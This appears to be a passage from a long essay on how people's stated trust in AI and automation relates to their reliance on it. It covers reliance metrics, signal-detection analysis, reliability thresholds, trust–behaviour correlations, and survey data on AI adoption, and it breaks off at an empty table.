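Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that how often people accept a system's answers is only loosely connected to how accurate their final decisions are. Suppose a system answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right, and a user accepts seven of its answers. Her final score can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she accepts.

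The same improvement in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. In another of their examples, people accept half of this system's answers and score 50%. One feature makes them accept only 30% of the answers, all of them correct. Another makes them accept 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Both features raise the score to 60%, so a firm that measured only accuracy would think them equally good.

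Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define good reliance case by case. As with the switch rate, people answer once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Only cases in which one party is right and the other wrong count towards their two rates:

relative AI reliance = times the person switches to the AI's right answer / times the person was wrong and the AI right

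relative self-reliance = times the person keeps a right answer / times the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a trainee at the analyst's firm labels 100 clauses as risky or safe, then sees the system's labels.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainee right at first** | 56 | 14 |
| **Trainee wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

The trainee alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. When they agree, he keeps his answer. He switches in 18 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, so his relative AI reliance is 0.75. He keeps his answer in 7 of the 14 cases where only he is right, so his relative self-reliance is 0.50. Including the 56 cases where both are right, he finishes with 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 correct labels. If he had settled every disagreement correctly, he would have had 94.

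Other researchers would score the trainee differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. Another ten used an older approach, which measures whether the final answer is right but not what the person thought at first. By that approach, he accepted 74 of the AI's 80 right labels, or 92.5%, and 13 of its 20 wrong ones, or 65%. The first figure overstates how well he used the advice, because he had already got 56 of those 74 clauses right by himself. The second includes six mistakes he had made before he saw the advice, so it overstates how often the advice misled him.

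The last two studies in the review used a method developed by Cabitza and colleagues, which measures whether advice improved or worsened the outcome. Raees and Papangelis found little agreement about which measures to use. Readers therefore need to know which cases the researchers counted before they can interpret a reported rate of over-reliance.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. An experiment that asks for a first answer, which people seldom give at work, may therefore find less switching than there would be in an office.

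Schemmer and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no test that counts reliance as appropriate if the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. The trainee passes by one clause, even though he gave up half of the right answers that the AI disputed. The two rates are more useful for identifying what he needs to improve.

A score of 94 is probably not a fair target either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people with the best result anyone could get from the information in the human's and the AI's predictions. If the trainee had only the two labels, and knew that the AI is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements where one of them is right, his best rule would be to always take the AI's label, which would score 80. To do better, he needs further information, such as the wording of the clause or a sign that the AI has missed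 a definition. His score of 81 suggests that he used a little of this information, though the one extra clause may have been luck.

### Telling good advice from bad

The trainee might improve by getting better at spotting wrong advice, or by becoming more or less willing to take advice in general. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two things. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between people and AI. The hit rate is how often a person follows right advice, and the false-alarm rate is how often the person follows wrong advice. Two numbers follow from these rates:

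d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 25% becomes −0.67. d′ measures discrimination, and is zero for someone who follows wrong advice as readily as right advice. c measures lean, and is negative if the person tends to accept advice, whatever its quality, and positive if they tend to reject it.

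Here is how the trainee compares with three other people who label the same 100 clauses and make the same first answers.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 | 81 |
| Same discrimination, leans towards own answers | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 | 78.5 |
| Better discrimination, no lean | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 84.5 |
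| No discrimination, no lean | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 75 |

A talk on how good the AI is would probably change the trainee's lean more than his discrimination. That could help him only a little, because even the best lean would give him a score of about 81.4 at his current level of discrimination. If he learned to recognise wrong advice more often, and held firm in 10.5 of the 14 cases instead of 7, he would score 84.5.

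The same analysis suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, and these averages give a d′ of only about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds and hardly able to tell when they should.

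Berger and colleagues show that the best way to improve people's use of AI advice depends on the task. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time, so people would have done much better by accepting more advice. In another on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. These people already had little bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, so they needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

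A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong or have only changed how readily they accept advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. Explanations can also make people favour their own answers. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people, explanations shown with confidence scores made participants better at keeping their own right answers but less willing to take right advice.

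Distrust is also no substitute for telling good advice from bad. When Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, those participants did worse than others who received neutral instructions.

### How reliable an aid has to be

If trust should match capability, there may be some level of capability below which people should not use a system at all. The best-known estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who compared people's performance with and without imperfect automated aids. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no clear difference to performance, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to help at 70% reliability (confidence interval 63% to 77%). Later researchers often put the threshold at 70% to 75%.

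Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. The researchers used the size of each effect, not just whether it was statistically significant, and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the threshold at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

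The evidence that unreliable aids do harm was also narrow, because all the negative effects in this analysis came from two studies by the same research group on very similar tasks. Without those studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold. Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. One that was right 60% of the time made people much worse at a simulated flight task, while one that was right 67% of the time made people much better at a visual search.

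A simple calculation suggests why no single figure fits every task. Advice improves a person's accuracy if the errors it corrects outnumber the right answers it spoils:

hit rate × share of cases where only the AI is right > false-alarm rate × share of cases where only the person is right

A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts both equally often, so the advice helps only if the AI is more accurate than the person. The trainee gets 70% of clauses right by himself, so if he could not tell the difference, the AI would have to be more than 70% accurate to help him. He actually accepts 75% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which lowers the threshold to about 61%, assuming that his errors and the AI's are independent. The analyst benefited from a system that was right only half the time because her check caught four errors in five.

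This calculation leaves out time and attention, which may explain some of the harm in the older studies. Many of them gave people several tasks at once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that people often rely on flawed automation to save attention for other work. In their experiment, 36 students sorted shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time, and with none. They took longer to reach correct answers with the 50% aid than with no aid, though the difference was fairly small. The 82% aid did not make them significantly faster than working alone. Even an aid that people could ignore may therefore slow them down.

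A system's reliability can be hard to state. Rein and colleagues scored the same aircraft warning software in two ways. It scored well above the 65% threshold when they gave it credit for staying silent about many pairs of planes that were in no danger, and below 39%, the bottom of the confidence interval, when they gave it no credit for silence. A controller who wants her trust to match the system's capability first has to decide which cases matter to her.

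### Work without a right answer

Deciding which cases matter is even harder when nobody can mark the answers. All the measures above assume that someone can tell whether the AI was right. That is reasonable for a lesion in a scan or a fake review, but much of what people now ask AI systems to do is more open-ended. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. If a manager asks an AI system how to tell an employee that he has been passed over for promotion, several replies may be good, and sensible people may disagree about which is best. It is then unclear what it would mean for 80% trust in the system to be well calibrated.

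A defender of calibration can reply that people can check parts of even open-ended work, such as whether a contract summary gives the right termination date. If two experienced lawyers separately mark what a summary should include and mostly agree, their agreement provides a standard for that part of the work. The manager can at least learn how often she has to rewrite the system's drafts. This reply shows that calibration can apply to much ordinary office work, but it limits trust to the parts people can check. A record of correct dates is weak evidence that the summary gives a risk the right emphasis.

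Another possible standard is to count the system as reliable if the user usually agrees with its advice. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. By this standard, a system that repeated the user's opinions would score very well, and she might be least likely to notice its mistakes.

### Accepting everything

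A different objection applies even when the right answers are known. Some users cannot tell good advice from bad, and they may do best by accepting all of it. If the trainee followed the system in a random share *p* of disagreements, the number of labels he got right would be:

56 + 24*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so he should always follow the system and score 80. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should always rely on it when it performs better than they do on average, and never when it performs worse.

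Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related result for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting an answer means choosing the opposite one. If the system does better than chance and the user cannot tell which of its answers are right, her expected accuracy rises steadily with the share she accepts. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time and she takes the advice to match trust to reliability too literally, accepting a random 70% of its answers, a habit psychologists call probability matching. She will be right only 58% of the time, because she rejects many more right answers than wrong ones. If she accepted every answer, she would be right 70% of the time.

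The result also means that as systems improve, users can overrule them less often without lowering accuracy. If a system is right 90% of the time, a user who overrules more than one answer in five will do worse than the system alone, however carefully she chooses which ones. If she can't reliably identify its mistakes, a firm that asks her to use her judgement may get worse results.

Calibration applies to what people believe about a system, not to how often they follow it. Someone can correctly believe that a system is right 70% of the time and still follow it every time because she has no better option. She needs that belief to decide whether to follow the system. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own and could not tell which of the system's answers were wrong, she should ignore it.

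The expected-value rule still applies, so a firm might let the trainee accept most labels without checking them but have a lawyer read every clause that could cost it millions.

The policy can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose an update lowers the system's accuracy from 80% to 60%. A trainee who accepts every label now gets 60 clauses in 100 right, fewer than the 70 he would get alone, and nothing on his screen shows the drop. If he still labels some clauses himself before seeing the system's labels, he will disagree with it on about 46 in every 100, up from 38. He would need a few hundred clauses to be reasonably sure the change was real, but he wouldn't need to know which labels were wrong.

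## Does stated trust predict what people do?

If trust governs delegation, people who report more trust in a system should hand over more work to it. This link should be fairly strong if trust must come first. It can be weaker under the comparison account, because self-confidence matters too. If trust and self-confidence vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, and delegation depends only on the gap between them, trust alone would have a correlation of about 0.71 with delegation. Anyone who thinks people can delegate without trust would expect a lower correlation, at least where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch.

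Most correlations found between stated trust and behavior are far below 0.71. Researchers disagree about whether this is because trust has little influence or because questionnaires and experiments measure it badly.

### The average across studies

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they relied on it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

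An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, covers 14 articles that measured trust by questionnaire and dependence by behaviour, such as turning the automation on or agreeing with its advice. The average correlation between the two was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

There are reasons to doubt the average. The 0.71 comes from one of Muir and Moray's plant experiments, which had only six operators, so its confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another of their experiments, also with six operators, gave −0.16. When the correlations are weighted by sample size, one article from 2020 accounts for about half the total weight. Its correlation was 0.30 for a lower degree of automation and 0.09 for a higher one, so the strength of the link may depend on how much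 the system does. Patton also notes that one article reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which may have skewed the average slightly.

Trust was more clearly linked to how closely people watched the automation. In studies that tracked eye movements, the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This figure comes from only 35 drivers and six plant operators, but it fits Ferrario and colleagues' idea that trusting a system means relying on it with little supervision. Two people may use a system equally often and differ mainly in how nervously they watch it. Patton argues that trust matters even when it does not change use, because people who have to depend on a system they distrust may be more stressed and have less attention for their other work.

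Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that changed the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised dependence, comparing effect sizes, which express a change relative to how much people normally differ. For example, if a more reliable system raised average trust by 0.8 standard deviations, dependence might rise by 0.4. A firm that upgrades its AI system and sees trust scores jump should therefore expect a smaller increase in how much its staff use it. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites three experiments for this result, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

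One reason for the difference is that the same circumstances can push trust and dependence in opposite directions. When a problem gets harder, a person needs more help, but the automation also makes more mistakes that she may notice. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which Wickens co-wrote, tested this with people steering a simulated ship to avoid collisions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants followed the automated advice less often on harder problems, apparently because its errors had lowered their trust. Although trust seemed to affect behaviour here, its correlation with following the advice was fairly low in both experiments.

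### Changing the system, the danger and the workload

Newer experiments show that trust and reliance can move separately or together, depending on what changes.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) varied how often an automated aid was right. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. The analysis included 40 people in each group.

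Average trust stayed roughly flat in both groups. Reliance, measured by the switch rate, tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant by itself. The changes were small, about two or three percentage points per block.

Participants may have followed the better aid more often without noticing that it was better. Suppose someone gets 70% of the images right alone. An aid that is always right disagrees with her only when she is wrong. With an aid that is right half the time and whose errors are unrelated to hers, she is wrong in 30% of their disagreements. As long as she feels less sure of her wrong answers, she will switch more often with the better aid, even if her opinion of it never changes. The researchers suggest that feedback might have helped participants judge their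 own performance. It would also have given them a better reason to revise their trust.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that trust and behaviour changed together. Forty people used an automated car in a driving simulator, where they could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and participants believed half their pay depended on how well they drove.

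| Average for each drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time on the video | 42% | 27% |

In a third drive, the car swerved sharply into the next lane. Trust fell by about a third and then recovered. Drivers watched the road more for a while and then returned to their videos.

These results suggest that trust ratings are related to behaviour, but they do not show that lower trust made people take over. Rain and swerving are good reasons to watch the road and would also lead a driver to rate the system lower, so the ratings and the behaviour could both be responses to the same danger. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of AI advice, found that falls in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching falls in reliance.

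Heavy workloads may weaken the link further. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators handle four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to automation at any time, and an on-screen prompt sometimes suggested doing so. They completed a questionnaire on their general trust in automation beforehand and another on their trust in this system after each of four five-minute trials.

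Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust in the system. Neither score predicted whether they delegated a task unprompted, whether they followed a prompt, or how long they left the automation on. Delegation varied widely with the kind of task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

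With only 17 people, a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The repeated trials help somewhat, but the study could still have missed a modest effect of trust. The aviators also rated the system after each trial, so the ratings could reflect what had just happened in that trial. Still, the differences between tasks were large enough to detect in this small group. The weak results for trust also agree with Short's description of research by Ku and colleagues (2025), in which trust predicted dependence better when workload was low.

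Similar evidence comes from people doing their own jobs. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI decision aid and compared four ways of presenting its estimates. Two designs had average trust scores of 3.08 and 2.77 and reliance scores of about 0.59. The basic design had a higher trust score, 3.16, but a reliance score of only 0.32. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, so the presentation seems to have changed how much drivers relied on the aid without clearly changing how much they trusted it.

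### Choosing a self-driving car

Survey researchers have often found that people who trust autonomous vehicles more are more willing to use them. *Does Trust Even Matter?* (Fink, Brown and colleagues, University of Maine, 2025) tested whether this holds for an actual choice. The researchers surveyed 444 people and sorted them into groups with high, moderate and low trust. Respondents trusted human rideshare drivers more than autonomous vehicles. In a later laboratory study, 72 of them chose between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and one with a human driver. Whatever their level of trust, 97% chose the autonomous vehicle.

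Fink and colleagues conclude that curiosity and immediate circumstances can outweigh stated trust. They also draw on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and try to reconcile the two. Someone who distrusts autonomous vehicles but has just chosen to ride in one might decide that this particular ride is safe.

The study is good evidence that people who report low trust in a technology may still try it. But it can show little about how strongly trust affects choices in general, because all but about two people chose the autonomous ride over the human driver. Even if those two had been the least trusting people in the group, the correlation between trust and choice would have been only about 0.4, assuming normally distributed trust scores. If the autonomous ride had cost more or taken longer, more people might have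 refused it, and researchers could have seen whether those people trusted it less.

The ride was also a novelty, and a person may accept one out of curiosity but still not want the same car to take her children to school. Because the ride was part of a university study, participants could reasonably assume that the researchers would not put them in serious danger. Those with little trust in autonomous vehicles may have had plenty of trust in the researchers. This supports the idea that people can delegate to a system they don't trust, because supervision by someone else can take the place of that trust. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people need trust to keep using an unsupervised system.

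### How much measurement error can explain

Defenders of trust questionnaires can point out that random error makes any correlation look weaker than it is. If the analyst gives her trust a 5 today and would have given it a 4 yesterday for no particular reason, part of her score is noise. Her behaviour is noisy too, since she may read a contract herself one afternoon simply because a meeting was cancelled. Statisticians call the share of variation in a measure that is not random error its reliability, which has nothing to do with the reliability of the AI system. The standard formula is:

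observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of behaviour measure)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.8 and 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.32 (0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5)), which makes a moderately strong relationship look rather weak.

This correction raises the average correlation in Patton's dissertation only a little. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.24. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliability of the behaviour measure would have to be about 0.11, meaning that almost nine-tenths of its variation was noise. One yes-or-no choice might be that noisy, but a count of 50 such choices would have a reliability of about 0.86, because random influences tend to cancel out. If noise were the main problem, experiments that count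 many choices should therefore find much higher correlations.

Measurement noise can also explain part of the finding that better automation raises trust twice as much as it raises dependence. If the trust measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the dependence measure 0.5, equal true effects would appear about 1.3 times as large for trust. Much of the difference would remain unexplained.

Participants in an experiment usually all see the same system and hear the same description of it, so their trust may vary less than it would among the public. This could also hide a relationship between stated trust and behavior, because small differences in trust can explain little of the variation in what people do.

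Combining different attitudes into one score can weaken the correlation further. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) found that a trust questionnaire designed to measure one attitude measures two, trust and distrust. A person can have some of both, as when the analyst expects the contract summaries to help her but also worries about what they leave out. The Army researchers used a total score, which may have contributed to their weak results.

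The questionnaires still have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for generative AI, describes work by McGrath and colleagues (2025) on a twelve-item trust scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and the short scale predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But intentions can differ from behaviour, as the ride study shows.

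### General trust and trust in a particular answer

A general attitude usually predicts a specific choice poorly. Someone may like technology and still ignore an AI system's advice about chest pain, perhaps because she has had the same pain before and knows the cause. A questionnaire about that piece of advice should predict her choice better than one about technology in general.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures trust in particular pieces of advice, and reports a test of it on 385 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms and chose emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Participants then saw advice from an AI model and chose again. The advice contradicted the first choice of 146 people, and the researchers checked whether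 those people switched to it.

| What the questionnaire asked about | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Trust in the automated system | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

Kopka and colleagues' preprint of December 2025 gave a slightly higher figure, 0.37, for the new scale. The pattern fits the argument that specific questions predict specific choices better than general ones do. A standard test for correlations from the same people suggests that the difference between 0.35 and 0.07 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 could be. The new scale may therefore predict no better than the general questionnaire about automated systems, although it clearly predicts better than asking people how they feel about technology.

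Participants completed the questionnaires after making their final choice. Someone who had just changed her mind because of the advice had a reason to say she trusted it. One item, "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", comes close to measuring whether she was happy with her choice. The correlation of 0.35 therefore cannot show that trust came first. However, the behaviour was a single decision, so noise may have made the relationship look weaker than it was.

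Raees and Papangelis also cite recent evidence that trust measures do not tell researchers whether people's reliance is appropriate.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

The low average correlation between stated trust and behavior describes differences between people. It does not show whether a person who comes to trust a system a little more between January and June also delegates more to it.

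| | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Clauses delegated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in January | 3 | 60 |
| Analyst in June | 4 | 70 |
| Lawyer in January | 5 | 30 |
| Lawyer in June | 6 | 40 |

The lawyer and the analyst each delegate ten more clauses when their trust rises by one point. But in both months, the lawyer trusts the system more than the analyst does and delegates less, perhaps because he is surer of his own reading. A researcher who surveyed them only in June would therefore find that higher trust goes with less delegation, while one who followed each of them over time would find that it goes with more.

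Early research on automation contains a hint of this pattern. Patton's dissertation lists three correlations from an 18-operator experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, and all three are slightly negative, between −0.17 and −0.23. But when Lee modelled how each operator's behaviour changed from trial to trial, trust and self-confidence together helped predict those changes. Under the comparison account, we would expect both results if operators who trusted the automation more also tended to be more confident in themselves, or had other reasons to prefer manual control.

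The best evidence that stated trust predicts behavior comes from studies that ask a narrow question just before a choice. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people's belief that the AI would be right predicted whether they delegated on the next trial. The question concerned the task at hand, and the researchers observed many choices from each person. A study that compares a general trust score with a single choice has neither advantage. But a belief about accuracy is narrower than trust as Lee and See define it. If that belief predicts delegation when broader trust scores do not, people may be acting on how often they expect the system to be right, and their wider feelings about it may have little effect.

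The gig drivers' results support the same conclusion. In one analysis, *Missing Pieces* related drivers' reliance to both their trust and how accurate they thought the tool's estimates were. Leaving trust out improved the statistical model's score on a standard measure of fit that penalises unnecessary variables.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether trust changes behaviour, researchers would have to change people's trust while keeping the system's performance and the downsides of using it the same. Making the system more accurate would not isolate the effect of trust, because people may respond to better answers without trusting the system more, as they perhaps did in the experiment with coloured squares. Making a drive more dangerous has a similar problem, because danger gives people reasons to take over that don't depend on trust.

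*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) comes fairly close to testing this. The researchers led some drivers to trust the automation too much and others too little, then compared a behavioural measure with a questionnaire. The two groups behaved differently, but their answers differed on only two questionnaire items, including "I trust the automation in this situation". The researchers recorded behaviour during each scenario but asked the questions afterwards, when the two groups' feelings may have become more alike. A questionnaire given too late can therefore miss an effect of trust.

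A more decisive experiment could have everyone label clauses with the same contract system, which would give them all the same answers, including the same mistakes. Beforehand, a randomly chosen half of the participants would see real examples of the system's past work that were mostly right, and the other half would see real examples with more errors. Participants would then rate their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves before choosing which clauses to delegate. They would get no feedback during the task, because seeing the results would bring the two groups' opinions of the system closer together.

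The researchers would also need to check that the examples had changed only trust. If seeing errors made people think the task was hard, they might lose confidence in their own ability and delegate more. Choosing examples of equal difficulty for both groups would reduce this problem.

If people delegate only once they trust a system, the group that saw more errors should delegate very little. The comparison account predicts that the examples would mainly affect people whose self-confidence lies between the two groups' levels of trust. Participants who are more confident in themselves than either group is in the system would keep the work whichever examples they saw. Researchers could also offer half of each group, again chosen at random, an easy and effective way to check the labels. If checking can replace trust, the two groups' delegation rates should be more similar among participants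 who are offered the check.

If each person made only one choice, such an experiment would need nearly 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in delegation from 50% to 60%. That is more than five times the number who chose a ride in Maine. Asking each person to make many choices would reduce the number of people needed and make the measure of behaviour less noisy.

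## Has the spread of AI depended on trust?

Many programmers use AI tools they don't fully trust. In a large 2025 survey, at least 24% of respondents used AI tools and distrusted the accuracy of their output. Such users should be rare if people adopt AI only once they trust it. It is less clear whether trust affects how often people use AI or how much they let it do, because most surveys provide more information about use or trust than about how the two are related, and few survey the same people more than once.

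### How many people use AI

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, about one in seven people alive. The figure shows how widely people have taken up AI, but it does not distinguish between someone who asks for a recipe and someone who leaves an agent to write software overnight.

Surveys of employees give more detail about how heavily people use AI. Gallup, an American polling company, asks US employees about this every quarter. The figures below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026), which covers 23,717 employees in February.

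| Use of AI at work | February 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |

An explanation based on trust has to account for why nearly half of employees rarely or never use AI at work, and why most of those who do use it don't use it every day.

The benefits are even more concentrated. A survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). The 9% of workers who said it saved them eight hours or more a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

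AI use is less common among businesses than among employees. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had reached a quarter by December 2026, when Fortune reported the bureau's figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Figures from before November 2025 are not directly comparable. That month, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function.

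The gap in AI use between businesses and employees exists partly because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Workers also sometimes used AI in firms that had not formally adopted it, so some of AI's spread has come from employees who didn't wait for their firm to vet a system.

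### What people distrust

None of these counts includes a measure of trust. Polls on attitudes to AI do, but they cover several different things under that heading.

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) draws on several of Navigator's own polls and focus groups. In December 2025, Navigator asked people nationwide whether they used AI, whether they were comfortable using it and whether its growing use concerned them. In July 2026, it asked people in battleground congressional districts, where elections are close, what they thought of AI companies. Stack Overflow (2025), a website where programmers answer each other's questions, asked its users how much they trusted the accuracy of the output from AI tools, and about 33,000 answered.

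| What the question was about | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the output | Users of Stack Overflow, 2025 | 33% trust it, 46% distrust it |
| Using the technology | US adults, December 2025 | 54% comfortable |
| AI companies | US battleground districts, July 2026 | 23% favourable, 65% unfavourable |
| Growing use of AI | US adults, December 2025 | 70% concerned |

The same person can give all of these answers. Someone may think that an AI company has too much political power and still expect its chatbot to translate a letter correctly. She may also find AI useful at work and worry that it will put her colleagues out of a job. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its polling from August 2026, reports that 62% of workers across 32 countries said AI had saved them time in the past year, while about two-thirds of workers in another Ipsos poll expected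 AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure.

The wording can also inflate hostility. In Navigator Research's July poll, 65% of people agreed with a statement that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite", sell addictive products and manipulate politics. A person who objected to any one of these things might have agreed with the whole statement. It did not cover whether AI systems give right answers.

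The December survey is more useful because the same people answered the questions on use and on attitudes. Of the Americans surveyed, 77% used AI and 70% were concerned about its growing use. These shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% both used AI and were concerned. Only 54% were comfortable using AI, so at least 23% used it without saying they were comfortable. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes the same combination in Britain, where half of people use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

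However, concern about a technology's growing use is a weak test of the claim that trust comes first, because a person can be concerned about cars and still trust her own. To test the claim, researchers need to know what people think of the output they rely on.

### Programmers who use tools they distrust

Software development is the best case for examining whether the spread of AI has depended on trust. Programmers took up AI early and have many chances to see it fail in their work, and Stack Overflow has asked them about both their use of AI and their trust in it.

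In 2025, 78.5% of the people who answered the survey's question on use were using AI tools, and 47.1% used them daily. Only 32.7% trusted the accuracy of the output. Even if all of them used AI, at least 45.8% of respondents used it without saying that they trusted it. Some of these users were neutral, but others distrusted the output. Of those who answered, 45.7% distrusted it and only 21.5% did not use AI. Even if every non-user was distrustful, at least 24.2% of respondents used AI despite distrusting it, more than half of all those who distrusted it.

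The same arithmetic doesn't show that any daily users distrusted the output, because the percentages for daily use and distrust add up to less than 100%. The published totals are consistent with no overlap between the two groups, though that is very unlikely.

These minimums also assume that mostly the same people answered both questions, which seems safe because the two totals differ by only about 400. The sample is a bigger problem. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that Stack Overflow recruited people mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users were more likely to take part. People who still visit a site where humans answer questions may well be more sceptical of AI than other programmers. The survey could therefore overstate how common distrust is, but that would not explain why so many distrustful people used AI anyway.

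A programmer who distrusts AI output can still have good reasons to use it. In the same survey, 66% had run into AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said debugging AI code took more time. Yet 52% said AI had improved their productivity to some extent. Correcting a draft can be faster than starting from nothing, particularly if running the code shows where it fails.

Trust and use also moved in opposite directions from one year to the next. The usage figures below come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the figures on attitudes come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025).

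| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
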